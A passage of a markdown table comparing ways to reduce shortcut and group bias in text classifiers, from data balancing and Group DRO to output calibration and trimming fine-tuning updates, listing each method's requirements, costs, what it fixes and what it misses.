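| **Data:** balancing | Group labels for the training data | Discarded or repeated text, but little computation | The link between a known group and a label | Proxies in the wording, and groups nobody listed |
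| **Data:** filtering | No list of shortcuts | A preliminary model and often most of the data | Some shortcuts that make examples easy | Dialect bias, and shortcuts in the remaining examples |
| **Data:** rewriting | Suspect features or a weak model that finds them | Text generation and label checks | Links between particular features and labels | Unlisted features, and new patterns from the edits |
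| **Data:** relabelling | Knowledge of which labels are doubtful | Time from suitable annotators | Bias in the labels themselves | Skew in which texts the dataset contains |
| **Training:** Group DRO | Group labels for the training data | Careful tuning and some average accuracy | High loss on a known group, even if the shortcut is rare | Groups without labels, and noisy labels |
| **Training:** product of experts | A model of the shortcut, hand-built or weak | Often one to four points of ordinary accuracy | Part of the reliance on word overlap and similar patterns | Dialect bias, and errors that move to other groups |
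| **Training:** last-layer retraining | A small dataset with balanced groups | Minutes of computation and some average accuracy | Reliance on identity terms, if the network has learned better features | Anything the network never learned |
| **Training:** reweighting early mistakes | Bias-conflicting examples in the training data | A second model and some ordinary accuracy | Shortcuts that the model learns first | Faint shortcuts, while wrong labels gain weight |
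| **Output:** class-frequency correction or calibration | Class frequencies or a batch of typical texts | Almost no computation, but more false alarms for rare labels | A general preference for one label | Shortcuts that affect only some texts |
| **Output:** separate thresholds | The group of every person or text | Lower accuracy and possible legal problems | A gap in true positive rates | Unequal false positive rates |
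| **Weights after training:** trimming the update | The original weights and some group labels | Up to two points of accuracy in the tests so far | Part of what fine-tuning added to a shortcut | Bias already present in the pretrained model |
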